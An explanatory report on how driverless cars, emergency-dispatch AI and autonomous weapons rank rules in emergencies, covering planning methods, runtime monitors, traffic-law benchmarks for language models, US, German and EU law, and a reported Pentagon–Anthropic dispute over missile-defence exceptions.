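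Because such a plan breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automated checker to approve it first. German law on driverless cars has a similar approval step. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Each of their plans covers only three seconds, so a remote assistant who needs twenty seconds to answer could approve a type of manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, but not the exact path.

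### Strict order against weighted costs

Most planners instead multiply each violation by a weight, add up the results and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose the weights for the car behind the solid line are 1,000 for each metre of missing gap, 40 for each second of delay to the engine and 5 for each second over the line. Staying in lane then has a total of 1,000, crossing at once has 630, and letting the cyclist pass first has 280. The car chooses the last option, as it does under the strict order.

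Now suppose traffic closes up, and a car that waits for the cyclist will be stuck over the line for 90 seconds. The cost of waiting rises to 690, so the car with weighted costs cuts in front of the cyclist to spend 80 fewer seconds over the line. Raising the weight on the cyclist's gap by half only increases the time over the line at which the car would cut in, from 78 seconds to 128. Doubling the weight would protect the cyclist on this street, but the car would cut in again if the next side road were 30 seconds away and waiting left it stuck over the line for three minutes. Under a strict order, no amount of time over the line could justify endangering the cyclist.

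A strict order also produces absurd results. The car would choose a plan that left it driving in the cycle lane for the next kilometre if that plan delayed the engine by 5.9 seconds instead of 6. This is because a tenth of a second on the second rule outweighs any difference on the third. The problem is worse with the first rule. If that rule counted every tiny probability of hitting somebody, the car might never pull out.

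Halder and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by sorting violations into bands. With two-second bands, delays of 5.9 and 6 seconds count as equal, and the software moves to the next rule. Delays of 5.9 and 6.1 seconds still fall into different bands, so a small difference can still determine the choice. Bands can also be too coarse. In their driving tests, collision avoidance was scored only as pass or fail. If no plan avoids a collision, all plans tie on that rule and the software chooses by the ambulance rule, even if that means a harder crash. Measuring the energy of the impact, as Censi and colleagues propose, would prevent this.

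Rulebooks let designers mix strict ranking with weighting by combining rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. A strict order is easier to defend where people's safety is at stake, while weights suit goals such as comfort and punctuality, where people routinely accept trade-offs.

### When the duty of care conflicts with the traffic code

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (*Journal of Law and Mobility*, 2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues use US law to decide where traffic law belongs in the order of priorities. They call a scenario exceptional if the duty of care owed to a road user conflicts with the traffic code, or if duties to two road users conflict.

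Their hierarchy puts the duty of care to every road user first, active avoidance of harm second, and the traffic code third. The car may break a rule in the code only to avoid or soften an imminent collision, and only if no lawful manoeuvre would do so, obeying the rule would cause greater harm, and breaking it would not endanger anyone else. These conditions follow the necessity defence, under which a court can excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Where the code uses words that need judgment, such as "practicable", the car may interpret them in favour of keeping traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

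D'Amato and colleagues turn this into software by drawing three zones around the car. Anything in the outermost zone may force an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle zone marks the minimum distance that the duty of care requires, and its size depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. The innermost is the collision zone, at or just beyond the bodywork. If the planner predicts that someone will enter the middle zone, the car must restore the distance lawfully. The car may break the code only if the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision zone, and the planned manoeuvre must end with the car driving lawfully again or in a safe state.

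In D'Amato and colleagues' main example, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. It does this even if the people in the other vehicle would probably have escaped unhurt, because the principles don't compare the severity of crashes. D'Amato and colleagues defend this by arguing that cars cannot reliably predict injuries and that the rule keeps uninvolved people out of the crash.

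The proposal is clear about collisions but much less helpful with the fire engine. No collision is imminent, so the car must stay behind the solid line unless the local code makes an exception for emergency vehicles. D'Amato and colleagues interpret harm as a collision, so harm to people in a burning building does not count. This definition is narrower than the law they started from. One of their own examples of necessity is a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They recommend that developers talk to regulators about rules that seem to hinder traffic without improving safety, which is sensible but has to happen before the emergency.

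### A simple controller in reserve

Planners and neural networks are often too complex for engineers to verify fully. Runtime assurance deals with this by adding a second controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains the standard design, called Simplex. A capable but unverified controller normally drives, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verifiable one when the system approaches an unsafe region. The automatic system that pulls a fighter jet up before it hits the ground works similarly.

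The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the car may travel another 3 metres before the switch, so the monitor must switch at least 25.5 metres from an obstacle. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, that distance rises to 40.5 metres.

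Engineers therefore have to certify the set of situations from which the backup can reach safety, and the complex controller is free to act only within that set. If they certify for wet roads alone, the backup will take over 15 metres too early on dry ones. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a system that calculates the set during operation to suit current conditions and chooses among several backups. The system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it also protected a controller trained by imitation.

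*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because testing and verification before release cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. The protection can guarantee safety only if a safe state exists and the backup can reach it in time. An airliner, for example, has no safe state until it lands. A backup that brakes to a halt in its lane in front of the fire engine blocks the street, even though it has done everything its designers verified.

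Existing monitors mostly check that the car won't collide or leave the road and that its next manoeuvre is possible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds checks that a command leaves the car able to complete its trip and keep out of restricted areas. Such a monitor could keep cars away from a fire if it is given the fire's location.

### Emergencies that nobody listed

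All of these designs rank general concerns, so they don't need a rule for each situation. This is the reply to the common objection that no list of rules can foresee every emergency. For example, three general rules already settle what a vehicle should do when a fire engine is behind it and a cyclist is alongside.

The order need not be complete either. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules, and estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They consider only the top priority, human safety, to be settled. They think regulators should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers can decide the rest. They also prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses an existing preference between two outcomes.

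The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also argued for simplicity in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015). A car cannot determine how many people are in the next vehicle or predict how badly a crash will hurt them. He therefore suggested weighting a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in lane, and accepting that they will sometimes fail.

This answers the objection for new combinations of familiar concerns, but not for a concern that no rule measures. If no rule mentions fire hoses, driving over one counts as no violation. The twelve rules that Halder and colleagues tested include none about obeying a police officer's hand signals, although an officer at the scene can overrule the traffic lights. A rule about officers would have to go near the top, where the proof doesn't apply, and engineers would need to recheck the decisions below it.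 The order must also be complete before the car can drive. At nuTonomy, developers resolve the remaining ambiguities, so the company decides whatever regulators leave open.

### Traffic law in code and language models

Many researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). A rule might state that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the junction. Translating an entire traffic code this way takes so much work that researchers often start with one part, such as motorway driving. Some newer systems look up the relevant law during the drive and have a language model advise the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights.

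Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to derive a car's duties from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. They first sorted laws and traffic scenes into a shared set of categories so the model would retrieve the right provisions. Its lists of required actions scored 0.73 out of 1 for overlap in wording with lists the researchers wrote by hand, while the best alternative scored 0.36. For prohibited actions, the scores were 0.77 and 0.39. Overlap in wording is a rough measure of legal accuracy, but a score of 0.73 suggests that the lists still contained omissions or mistakes.

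Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 self-driving systems from research institutions at a competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The 15 scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so these figures don't show how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent an ambulance as another moving box, with no record of its legal priority. Without that information, a system can't apply the rule about yielding to ambulances, however highly the rule is ranked.

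Another approach is to train the driving model on the rules. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They took a model that turns camera images into steering and throttle commands and rewarded it for following three parts of the British Highway Code: safe speed, following distance and giving way to vulnerable road users. The best version passed 97.6% of rule checks on recorded simulator scenes, up from 92.9%.

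Before this training, the model passed 92.9% of the checks even though it never slowed down when it had to give way to a pedestrian. After training, it always slowed down. Compliance on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, but following distance improved only slightly. The model improved partly by braking more often, which may not suit an emergency in which the car has to move. The training reward also averages the rules without ranking them, so failing to give way to a child lowers the reward as much as driving slightly too close to the car in front. Because the same rule checker supplied both the reward and the test, the test would have missed any mistake in the checker's version of the Highway Code.

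Language models seem to have the most trouble applying rules when the rules conflict. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that process both images and text, using multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries. The questions had five levels of difficulty, from a single rule up to cases where one rule requires an action and another forbids it. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and fell most on the conflicts. Thirty human drivers scored above 98%, which suggests that most drivers share the order of priority behind the correct answers. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current ones may do better. Training on the benchmark's own questions also brought large improvements.

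## Civil law on machines in emergencies

Engineers who rank traffic rules for cars need to know which violations the law will accept. For human drivers, this has long depended on what the driver knew and could do at the time. Lawmakers have begun to write separate rules for machines, and most of these place the duty on the company or a person at a remote desk.

### How the law treats people

Under sections 21055 and 21056 of the California Vehicle Code, drivers of ambulances, fire engines and police cars may pass a red signal or exceed the speed limit when answering an emergency call with lights and siren. This is pre-delegated authority, meaning permission given before an emergency to act during it without asking again. Drivers must still judge each junction on arrival, because the law requires due regard for everyone else's safety and the exemption does not protect a driver who uses it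 arbitrarily.

Other drivers have no such exemption. Section 21806 requires them to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stop until the emergency vehicle has passed. A driver who crosses a stop line to make room for an ambulance would probably have to rely on the necessity defence.

Under California's standard jury instructions, that defence requires that the defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and created no greater danger than the one avoided. The defendant must also have actually and reasonably believed at the time that the act was necessary, and must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. A driver who checked that the junction was clear before edging forward for an ambulance has a fair chance of meeting all of these conditions, but one who pulled out without looking does not.

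Necessity is mainly a defence to a criminal charge. In civil injury claims, American courts have a related rule called the sudden-emergency doctrine. Under this rule, people who face an unexpected danger that they did not cause are not negligent if they act as a reasonably careful person would in the same situation, even if a different choice later turns out to have been safer. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber jumped into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked suddenly and leapt out, and the moving cab hit a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver was not negligent. Some states have since dropped the doctrine as a separate instruction, because the ordinary test of negligence already takes the circumstances into account.

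### When the choice was made months earlier

A driverless car has no beliefs that a court could examine, so the court has to look at the people who designed it. They made their choice perhaps a year before the ambulance arrived, and this changes almost every part of the necessity defence. They could not have believed that crossing this line at this moment was necessary, because they knew nothing about this junction. They also had legal alternatives that a driver with forty seconds to act lacks, such as asking the regulator for an exemption.

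The sudden-emergency doctrine fits self-driving cars even less well. A company that runs hundreds of cars in a city should expect an ambulance to come up behind one at a red light, even though this surprises a human driver. The doctrine also allows for shock, which software does not experience. Planning software can still run out of time to calculate, as tests of minimum-violation planning have shown, but its designers can measure that limit before they release the car.

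In 2017, the ethics commission that advised the German government on driverless cars reasoned that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. Courts make such judgments afterwards, in light of special circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could readily turn them into general rules for a program.

Programming the choice in advance also has an advantage, because a court or regulator can assess it as a policy. Suppose a company lets its cars cross the stop line whenever the junction appears empty, and this helps 1,000 ambulances but causes one collision. A human driver in that collision would answer for a single decision. In a California product case, the company can try to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, and it can include the other 999 or so trips among those benefits. The same reasoning can count against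 a company that programs its cars never to cross, because it chose that behavior for the whole fleet, whereas a driver who hesitates once may have been frightened.

California's permit rules include a form of necessity. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users. This exception is looser than the courtroom defence because it does not mention an emergency, a lack of alternatives or a comparison of harms.

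Read literally, the exception also fails to cover some ambulance journeys. A patient inside an ambulance is arguably a road user, but a patient waiting at home is not. A car could therefore cross the line for an ambulance taking a patient to hospital but not for one on its way to someone having a heart attack, although the car cannot distinguish the two journeys with its cameras and microphones.

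### California's deadlines

California's main emergency duties fall on the company under AB 1777, a law passed in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. Its central provision, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, took effect on 1 July 2026. The text on FindLaw defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

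The company must run a telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of its cars is on a public road, and a remote operator must pick up within 30 seconds. Each car must have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach an operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has manual controls that a person on the spot can use, police and firefighters must have access to them.

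Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, an electronic order that a company's cars leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. Officials must state in the message how long the order will last, and they can extend it.

These deadlines cover only what the company does. An operator who answers in 29 seconds has met the first deadline even if the car then takes ten minutes to move. California's DMV deliberately limited the geofencing rule in the same way. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records complaints that an earlier draft went beyond the statute. The department agreed and changed the wording, so that a manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet". Its public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026), describes a stricter rule, under which cars inside the zone must leave and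 no others may enter. The regulations set no deadline for the last car to leave.

The narrower duty makes practical sense because a company can control when it sends an instruction, but a car surrounded by stationary traffic may be unable to leave within any fixed time. Officials, however, need the street to be empty. A duty to report which cars are still inside the zone would help them without requiring companies to move cars that are stuck, but section 38751 does not include one.

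The regulations treat heavy trucks differently. When no driver is present, the remote staff must follow directions from first responders if the planned route is closed. If the detour breaks a legal limit on height, length or weight, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether the new route is legal and safe for it. The regulations set no time limit for this check. If a fire officer wants a truck out of a street, it may therefore have to stay nearby until someone has checked the weight limit of a bridge, but this delay may prevent a worse emergency at the bridge.

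### Citations and fines

Police officers in California can now issue a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its autonomous cars appears to break a traffic rule. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. The DMV may then ask for video and for records of the car's speed, steering and braking.

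A notice carries no set penalty, and the committee found it unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. Police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department relies largely on the company to report its own violations. By contrast, a human driver who gets enough tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence.

The DMV's stronger power is over the permit. Before April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. It can now also restrict a fleet's size, hours or roads, and can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". In November 2026 it used that finding to bar the robotaxi company Waymo from state freeways after a series of incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Such a restriction can cost a company far more than a traffic fine, but it comes after the event and gives little guidance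 on what a car should have done at a particular junction.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, but its provisions, including fines for blocking emergency crews, do not take effect until 1 July 2028. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to send a technician immediately when an emergency official asks for one. City and county lawyers will be able to sue for up to $5,000 each time a company breaks the law's rules on technicians or on warning local authorities of fleetwide failures. They will also be able to seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The money goes to the city or county that sued.

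The 30 minutes start when the official requests a technician. An official may make that request after concluding that the remote staff cannot solve the problem, so the car may already have been in the way for some time. A 30-minute limit is useful at a long warehouse fire, but a patient in cardiac arrest can die much sooner. The company would not owe the larger fine for a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes, though it could still owe the smaller one if it sent nobody.

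An earlier version of the bill required technicians to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law leaves response times to DMV guidelines, which may vary with location, traffic and fleet size. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* had objected that an earlier text set rigid mandates that contradicted AB 1777 and the DMV's pending rules. A single statewide limit would have been hard to meet on rural highways, but flexible guidelines leave fire crews less certain about when help will arrive.

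Avoiding the fines is unlikely to save a company enough to pay for much extra staff. Ten obstructions of more than 30 minutes would cost it at most $100,000, while keeping one technician on duty around the clock for a year would cost about $148,000 at California's 2026 minimum wage. The record of violations may matter more than the money, because courts must consider whether a violation was isolated or repeated, and the DMV can use the same events against a company's permit. San Francisco may add its own fines. A city supervisor called for them in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), and SB 1246 leaves other local enforcement powers in place.

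SB 1246 also covers situations where many cars need help at once. From July 2028, companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars off. They must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they identify in their planning. A company that underestimates this number could therefore meet the network requirement and still run short of capacity. The staffing duty is stricter because it applies to every request, regardless of the forecast.

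### Texas and the federal government

Texas relies more on preparation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The underlying statute, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, requires companies to explain to first responders how to contact support staff, recognise whether a car is driving itself, and remove it safely from the road. A firefighter who has read the plan may save several minutes. But a plan describes only what a company intends to do, and the Texas statute has no equivalent of California's 30-second limit. Its main sanction is the state's power to restrict or withdraw a company's authorisation to operate.

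No binding national rule governs how driverless cars must treat emergency crews. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of interference. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter set no performance standard and asked companies to bring proposed solutions to meetings. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer would establish a 30-second hotline, geofencing orders lasting up to 72 hours, and civil penalties. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how cars support responders.

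Federal law could also weaken the state rules. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state law, so that requirements would not differ between states. A company would find one national hotline rule easier to follow than fifty. The effect on emergency crews would depend on whether the national rule was as demanding as the state rule it replaced.

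### Germany's human approval

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since 2021, covers driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. If a vehicle can continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor and sends the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it.

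The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so when the vehicle needs a decision, it must signal early enough for the supervisor to make one. The Act does not set a time limit in seconds for the reply. If a manoeuvre set by the supervisor would endanger anybody, the vehicle must refuse it and return to the minimal risk condition.

This arrangement ranks danger to people above the supervisor's instruction, and the supervisor's approval above the ordinary traffic rule. The ranking keeps a person responsible for deliberate rule-breaking without letting that person override the sensors. It also means that the supervisor can block a sensible manoeuvre by wrongly refusing it, and the vehicle can block an approved one by wrongly detecting a danger. Where harm is unavoidable, the Act gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

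The car stays put by default, so waiting a minute for approval harms nobody if it is stuck behind a broken-down lorry on a quiet street. The law works less well when the stopped car is itself the obstacle.

### Emergency calls in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act largely leaves driverless cars to separate vehicle legislation, but it does regulate AI used in emergency response. Annex III classes as high-risk systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical crews, prioritise their dispatch, or triage emergency patients. Providers must assess such a system before putting it on the market and meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and record-keeping.

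Article 14 requires that a system be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every output, so a system can comply whether the human is in the loop or on the loop.

That choice matters during a surge of calls. Suppose a dispatcher takes 20 seconds to check each priority the software assigns. Six calls a minute would keep two dispatchers fully busy, and 30 calls a minute during a flood would require ten. A call centre that requires approval for every call will then delay ambulances, while one that lets the software proceed may send them to the wrong patients first. Article 14 permits either arrangement if the oversight suits the risks and the context, and leaves the decision to the provider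 and the call centre.

Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system and request permission during or after its use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs.

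Discarding outputs makes sense for a list of suspects but has much less effect on dispatch, because the ambulances have already gone. The exception postpones the formal assessment, but before approving the system, the authority must still conclude that it meets the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. A city can therefore get a new triage tool quickly in a disaster, but the Act does not let it remove the people who supervise the tool.

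These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III, so when they bind a call centre depends on that amendment.

### One ambulance under three kinds of law

The car at the red light, with an ambulance behind it and forty seconds until the signal changes, shows how differently these methods work.

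A paramedic in California could telephone the company or walk up to the car and use the voice device. If the operator answers after 30 seconds and needs another ten to understand the request, the company has met the state's deadline, but the light has already changed and the call has not helped the ambulance. The two-minute geofencing deadline is longer than the decision window, though it could work well for a fire engine that is five minutes away. Officials could send the message when the engine sets out, which would leave three minutes for the cars to clear the street after the company instructs them.

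Section 38751 requires the operator to be able to move the car as the paramedic directs, but it does not excuse running a red light on those directions. Even if the operator answers quickly, a cautious company might therefore wait for a police officer, whose authority over traffic is clearer.

German approval could be quicker. If the supervisor answers in 20 seconds, the ambulance gets through 20 seconds early. But the duty to seek approval applies when the car can continue its own journey only by breaking the law. Read literally, it doesn't require this car to ask, because the car can continue lawfully once the light changes. Section 38 of the German Road Traffic Regulations separately requires road users to clear the way immediately for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren. A designer could argue that crossing the line to obey section 38 is still a breach that needs approval, or that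 the car should obey without asking anyone, which would spare the patient the 20-second wait.

An exception granted afterwards allows the fastest response. The car checks the junction and crosses the line within a few seconds, and the company later defends the decision with the recorded data. This is also the only one of the three methods that works if the radio link fails. But nobody checks the decision before the car moves, so if the car misjudges the cross traffic, the mistake may be found only after it has hit someone. The uncertainty may also discourage companies from using the exception, because crossing the line exposes the car's owner to a notice, a lawsuit and an argument about what was "necessary", while an owner whose car stays behind the line can point to a clear rule.

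Lawmakers could reduce that uncertainty by giving cars that make way a narrow version of the permission ambulance drivers already have. For example, the law might let a driverless car cross a stop line at walking pace when an ambulance with its siren on is directly behind and the junction is empty. The car would not need to wait for an operator, and the company would not have to guess how a court might rule. But the rule would have to specify how strong the evidence must be that the junction is empty. The necessity defence leaves that judgment to the driver, and California's safety exception leaves it to the manufacturer.

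## Military law, weapons policy and the dispute over missile defence

Armed forces already use the kind of narrow advance permission that driverless cars lack. A commander can authorise an air-defence battery to fire by itself at anything that meets set criteria. The battery needs this permission more than a car does because it has no safe state to fall back on.

### Distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions

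The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts its core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the principle of distinction, which protects civilians from deliberate attack and forbids attacks that cannot be aimed specifically at military targets. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Under Article 49, violence in defence is also an attack, so both rules apply to a battery that fires at an approaching bomber.

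Article 57 also requires precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. Forces must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

The Protocol does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it in 1998, it took the word to mean what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military, and several other states have said much the same. The time available is one of those circumstances, so fewer checks are feasible when there is less time to decide.

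Suppose a battery guarding a port detects an unidentified aircraft and has 60 seconds to decide. A radio call to the aircraft takes 20 seconds, a query to a neighbouring radar takes 25, and a search of civil flight plans takes 30. The crew has time for any two of these but not all three. If it had only 25 seconds, it would have time for just one. A crew that never searched the flight plans may therefore have done everything feasible.

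The crew's commander may not have the excuse of too little time to search the day's flight plans, because somebody could have loaded them into the system that morning and made the search almost instant. Article 57 also applies to planners, so a shortage of time when the decision comes does not excuse a failure to prepare. Car designers are in a similar position under the necessity defence.

The word "feasible" qualifies only the precautions. The bans on attacking civilians and causing excessive harm apply however little time is left. Article 50 requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, although Britain has said this does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Protocol does not require a person to approve each shot, but its duties fall on people, so a commander who lets a machine fire is still responsible for the attack.

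### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. According to DefenseScoop (2023), it treats a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

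This phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. An operator who approves every shot exercises judgment, but a captain who switches on a ship's guns for an hour, knowing what they will fire at, may also be exercising it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American allies use similarly loose terms. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

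The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. This default is cautious for a weapon searching for vehicles behind enemy lines, but a weapon that breaks off while defending a ship may let an incoming missile through.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development starts. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment restarts the process.

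Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must fire at "materiel", meaning equipment, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle. A time-critical attack leaves too little time to deal with each target, while a saturation attack brings too many targets at once. Suppose 200 drones approach a base over two minutes and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. One operator could approve 24 shots in that time, so approving one for every drone would take nine operators working almost without pause.

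The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgment. The exemption seems to cover more than the word "materiel" suggests. Although people are not materiel, an aircraft with a pilot in it is, so the exemption may cover a shot that kills the pilot.

### Rules under revision

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a modest revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The 2023 text is the latest known version and probably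 still applied in December 2026, but a new version could widen the exemption or shorten the review.

The Pentagon can make such changes without Congress because the directive is its own policy. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would put the human-judgment rule and the senior review into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and would ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association was unsure whether the draft would pass. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive.

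International talks have moved slowly. A group of government experts has met in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states told the group that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. The talks had put no binding limit on any military by December 2026, because even if that conference chose to open negotiations, states would still have to write and ratify a treaty.

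Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and restrict how long, where and on what scale they operate. An interceptor aimed at incoming missiles could meet those conditions.

### The missile question and the disputed answer

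In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over who may limit a weapon in advance. The US military was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted to replace these limits with permission for all lawful uses. His office is one of the three that review autonomous weapons before development.

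During the negotiations, Michael asked what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Accounts of the reply differ. People familiar with the administration said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, saying Amodei answered that officials could call and the two sides would work it out.

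Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses". Reports of the exchange also differ. Albergotti dates it to early December and describes hypersonic missiles, while The Philadelphia Inquirer article dates it to January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile.

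Michael later gave his own account to Pirate Wires (2026). In his scenario, a barrage of hypersonic missiles leaves 90 seconds to act, and no human can respond in time. He said Anthropic conceded this might be an exception but added, "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception". He also said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

Both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence in some form. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael himself recalls the company offering exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. The two sides disagree about whether the military would have had to ask each time. A written exception would delegate authority in advance and use none of the 90 seconds, while a telephone call would put the company in the loop. Even if Anthropic picked up within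 30 seconds, as California requires of robotaxi companies, only a minute would remain to explain the attack, get permission, launch the interceptor and reach the missile.

Michael objected to written exceptions because nobody could list them all. According to SecurityWeek, he said on the All-In podcast that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Critics of rule hierarchies make the same objection about cars, and the reply is similar. A contract can permit a general class of action, such as intercepting incoming weapons, without describing each attack. But some cases will be borderline, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide whether they were permitted.

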